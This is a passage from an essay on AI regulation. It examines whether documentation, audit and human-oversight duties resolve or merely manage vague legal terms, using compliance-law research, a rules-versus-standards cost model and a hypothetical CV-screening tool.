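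Records and audits could help AI law develop by supplying cases. Suppose 60 vendors register CV-summary tools as exempt from the EU's high-risk rules, saying the tools are only "preparatory". Inspectors then visit 20 employers that use the tools and find that recruiters at 15 of them reject applicants after reading only the summary. The Commission would then have evidence for changing the conditions of the exemption.

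There is little sign yet that the three duties are resolving the uncertainty. The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" because one person asked a credit agency to explain a score, not because of a file or an audit. The EU rewrote "safety component" before any provider had to write a technical file under the high-risk rules. New York State's auditors found many potential problems in published bias audits, but New York City has not changed its rule. The EU evidence is weak either way, because the duties most likely to produce useful cases do not apply until December 2027.

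The clearest example of convergence is California's SB 53, which made the industry's practice of publishing safety frameworks a legal duty. But the law still lets each developer choose its own danger thresholds. Accounting rules standardize much more, including how a company values its inventory and when it records a sale.

### When courts accept the paperwork

Convergence can also let companies decide what the law demands of them. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work in the United States but did not define it. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and equal-opportunity offices, none of which the statute required. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* (2011) that judges increasingly treated the mere existence of such structures as a sign that the employer had not discriminated.

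Trained law students recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. A judge "deferred" to one of these by counting it in the employer's favour without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. By 1999 judges deferred in more than 35% of trial-court opinions, up from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s. In the appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

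Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to study who won. In one case they describe, the employer's policy told staff to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and offered no protection against retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem with reporting but ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

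Across the sample, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two thirds lower for each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it, after controlling for the type of case, the court and the judge's politics. An employee who would otherwise have had an even chance would have a one-in-four chance. The odds were about 70% lower when judges examined a structure and found it adequate, so unexamined structures were almost as good for employers as those a judge had examined and approved.

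Judges could defer in a similar way in AI cases. Edelman and colleagues found deference most likely when judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motive. Whether a recruiter seriously considered a CV is also hard to observe, and a court might accept a training certificate and a log of clicks in place of direct evidence. California's SB 813 gives weight to voluntary audits, and EU law gives weight to harmonised standards, so a busy judge has another reason not to inquire further.

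If courts did this routinely, a company's choice would start to bind others. Lawyers could predict the outcome of a case and courts would enforce it, so the term would be resolved. But the term's meaning would have come from the companies the law was meant to restrain.

### From discrimination law to privacy and auditing

Waldman finds the same process in privacy law and describes how it unfolds, following a theory that Edelman called legal endogeneity:

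- A vague or procedural law leaves compliance staff to decide what it demands.
- They treat it mainly as a risk of lawsuits and fines, and create forms, training courses and offices to reduce that risk.
- Other companies copy these measures.
- People with a complaint have to deal with the company's own procedures, and come to regard these as what the law requires.
- Courts and regulators eventually accept the measures as compliance.

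Waldman interviewed 13 privacy compliance professionals, and 11 agreed with an executive who had said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". This shows a defensive motive, but the log would still be useful to an investigator looking into a rejected applicant's complaint. Its value depends on whether it records anything that could count against the company. Waldman also believes the process is still incomplete in privacy law, and that legislators and regulators can reverse it.

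Power made a related criticism of audits in *The Audit Society*. He traced their rapid growth in Britain and North America since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability, and argued that auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of its work, because control systems leave a trail an auditor can follow. The public then feels reassured whether or not the work is any good. The process audit that passed the CV vendor's tool despite its low shortlisting rate for women would reassure the public in the same way.

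### How strong is the sceptics' evidence?

In *The audit society*, a follow-up article to the book, Power (2000) accepted that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support, including the claim that auditing had also grown outside Britain. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) responds to critics who said that the book concentrated on Britain, did not explain how the effects of auditing persist and change, and tended to select cases in which those effects had already appeared. Studying only audits that went wrong cannot show how often audits go wrong. In the Gujarat trial, better incentives made auditors report more truthfully and factories pollute less, which shows that an audit can do more than reassure.

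Krieger and colleagues also acknowledge that a judge who has already decided against an employee may mention the employer's policies afterwards to justify the ruling. They give two reasons to doubt that this fully explains the link between deference and employer victories. Deference made the most difference in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees. It was also associated with employer victories when employers asked for judgment without a trial, a stage at which judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour. But the analysis could not control for the strength of each employee's evidence, so some employers with good policies may have won because the evidence against them was weak.

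Some compliance structures do have an effect. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which plans increased the number of women and minority managers when they set concrete goals and deadlines and someone held the company accountable for them. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's later book on the subject, leaves the question of when symbolic structures might be effective to future research. Judging by the research on managers, a dated target in the CV vendor's file, such as halving the gap for career breaks by June, would probably do more than a statement of commitment to fairness.

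Unsettled legal terms also make it harder to call a structure "merely symbolic". Critics of equal-opportunity offices could point to how many women and Black employees a company promoted. A critic of the CV tool's paperwork has to say what counts as fair, and may have to choose between equal shortlisting rates and equal treatment of qualified applicants. Without a definition of fairness, the critic can show that the paperwork changed nothing, but not that it failed to make the tool fair.

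### When a fixed rule is worth its cost

The dangers of managing a term give legislators a reason to settle it instead, and *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) offers a way to decide when that is worthwhile. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards, when a court or official applies it to what they did. ("Standard" here does not mean the technical documents that standards bodies write.) A rule usually costs more to write, because somebody has to investigate and decide its content in advance. A standard costs more each time people use it, because they must work out what it demands.

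Let *R* and *S* be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and *r* and *s* the costs of applying each of them once. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of uses is greater than

(*R* − *S*)/(*s* − *r*).

Suppose the EU could either leave "appropriate" accuracy open for a type of AI system or publish a numerical test. The figures are invented.

| | Leave "appropriate" open | Publish a test |
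|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing it | €200,000 | €3 million |
| Cost to each provider of applying it | €60,000 | €10,000 |
| Total for 10 providers | €0.8 million | €3.1 million |
| Total for 56 providers | €3.56 million | €3.56 million |
| Total for 400 providers | €24.2 million | €7 million |

The test becomes cheaper once more than 56 providers need it. Hiring tools could easily have that many providers, while a specialised system made by ten companies would not. Kaplow's reasoning also favours rules because people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, a benefit the table leaves out.

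The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how common an activity is. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, notes that a field may produce few reported cases even though people constantly face the same question, for example because they settle most disputes. CV tools may likewise rank millions of applicants without any court ruling on their accuracy.

Kaplow also doubts that waiting for cases to accumulate is a good way to learn. Courts often announce a precedent knowing little more than they did when the question first arose, and everyone goes without guidance in the meantime. Commissioning a study may work better. Once vendors of hiring tools have to write technical files, the Commission could ask national authorities for anonymised test results from those files instead of waiting for a dispute to reach the Court of Justice. If everyone knew that inspectors would rely on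 the study, it would work much like a rule even if no legislator adopted it.

### The danger of settling a term too early

A rule can keep a mistaken belief in force. Carey gives the example of EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which rested on the belief that letting small fish escape would protect stocks. Experts later questioned this, because catching the largest fish removed those most likely to produce large offspring. Knowledge about AI may change faster than knowledge about fish stocks. In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025) argues that the Act gives a false sense of certainty by treating categories such as "general-purpose AI" as settled. Researchers had rarely used that term before legislators adopted it. Khutsishvili would prefer provisional categories that regulators regularly revise with advice from several disciplines.

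Kaplow would answer that rules can change too, as tax codes often do, and that they guide people in the meantime. But frequent changes are expensive. If the numerical test in the example became obsolete every year, the authority would have to spend €3 million a year replacing it, which would be worthwhile only if at least about 60 providers needed a new assessment each year. This helps explain why a fixed rule suits hiring tools better than it suits the danger thresholds of frontier models, which few developers have to set and which may soon be out of date.

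Precise rules can also help people who want to evade them, a problem Kaplow associates particularly with tax. If the law treated any hiring tool with an impact ratio of at least 0.80 as fair, a vendor could adjust its tool until it scored 0.81 on the test data and stop looking for other forms of bias.

### Should fairness stay open to argument?

Better information would not remove every objection to fixing a term's meaning. W. B. Gallie, who described contested concepts as open to endless dispute, thought that competition between rival uses could help sustain or develop what people valued in those concepts. Arguments about fairness in hiring have worked this way. Employers once saw little wrong with a height requirement that excluded most women, and changed their practices after others objected. If a legislature had defined fairness as applying the same requirement to everyone, those objections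 would have had less legal force.

But this argument counts only against closing the debate, and a legislature can make a decision while leaving the debate open. It could require hiring tools to shortlist qualified men and women at similar rates, set the largest permitted gap, and review the rule after three years. Employers would know what to do during those years, and people who preferred another measure could campaign to change it. If the law leaves "fair" undefined, the CV vendor still has to choose a measure when it designs the tool. That choice settles the question for applicants, who may never learn that the vendor made it.

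### What lasting uncertainty costs

One drawback of managing the uncertainty without resolving it is unequal treatment. Suppose one vendor decides that a hiring tool is accurate enough if it does better than recruiters working alone, who find 71% of qualified applicants. Its tool finds 72%. A competitor aims for the best result it can achieve and reaches 85%. Out of 1,000 qualified applicants, the first tool misses 280 and the second misses 150. Both vendors describe their tool's accuracy as "appropriate" in their files and give reasons that an inspector can read. They have managed the uncertainty well, but an applicant's chances still depend on which vendor the employer chose.

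Uncertainty also favours large companies. If working out what "appropriate" means cost €60,000, it would take 6% of annual revenue for a vendor with revenue of €1 million, but 0.06% for one with €100 million. Large companies benefit again when courts define terms case by case. Krieger and colleagues build on the legal scholar Marc Galanter's 1974 argument that parties who go to court repeatedly have an advantage over those who go once. An employer with many cases can settle the ones it might lose and fight those likely to produce a helpful precedent. A rejected applicant usually has only one case, and cares more about winning it than about setting a precedent.

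Finally, paperwork can create false confidence. In a survey that Waldman cites, more than half of Americans believed that a company with a privacy policy does not share customers' information with anyone, although such a policy only states what the company does with that information. In experiments that Krieger and colleagues cite, White people and men rated an organisation as fairer to minorities and women if it had diversity programmes, even when the facts showed that it had disadvantaged those groups. The words "independently audited" or "reviewed by a human" may falsely reassure applicants in the same way. Green similarly worries that human oversight makes flawed systems look safe.

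These drawbacks grow the longer a term stays open. Leaving a term open for three years may be a reasonable way to learn what the rule should require, provided it leads to public, comparable decisions. If the term is still open after 15 years and every vendor still uses its own measure, the uncertainty mostly benefits those who can afford to argue about what the term means.

### Three duties and four kinds of doubt

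The table below applies the argument to doubts about scope (what counts as AI), unit (where a model ends and a system begins), classification (which uses are high-risk) and standard (what is good enough). Some cells contain two verdicts because the result depends on how a law frames the duty or how people carry it out.

| | Documentation | Third-party audit | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Hides: a company that decides its spreadsheet is not AI writes no file, and need not record the decision | Hides: a missing audit may be a breach or may mean that the law does not apply, which is the problem of null compliance | Hides: a recruiter who only clicks "confirm" can make an automated decision appear to fall outside a rule on "solely" automated ones |
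| Unit | Manages: the file identifies the version and its components, so others can see where the vendor drew the line | Manages if the report names the version and settings tested; hides if it says only that "the tool" passed | Hides: a recruiter sees a score and cannot tell whether the model, its instructions or a filter produced it |
| Classification | Manages if the provider registers an exemption with reasons; hides if it decides that the use is not on the list at all | Hides: auditors mostly see systems whose companies already accept that the rules apply | Hides: an exempt tool needs no overseer under the high-risk rules, so nobody has to notice that recruiters treat its summaries as verdicts |
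| Standard | Manages if the file gives measurements and reasons; hides if it only asserts that accuracy is "appropriate" | Resolves how to measure where the law prescribes a metric; manages whether the result is acceptable if the auditor states a criterion | Resolves one point, since a high-risk tool that nobody can override fails; manages the rest only if reviewers record why they agreed or disagreed |
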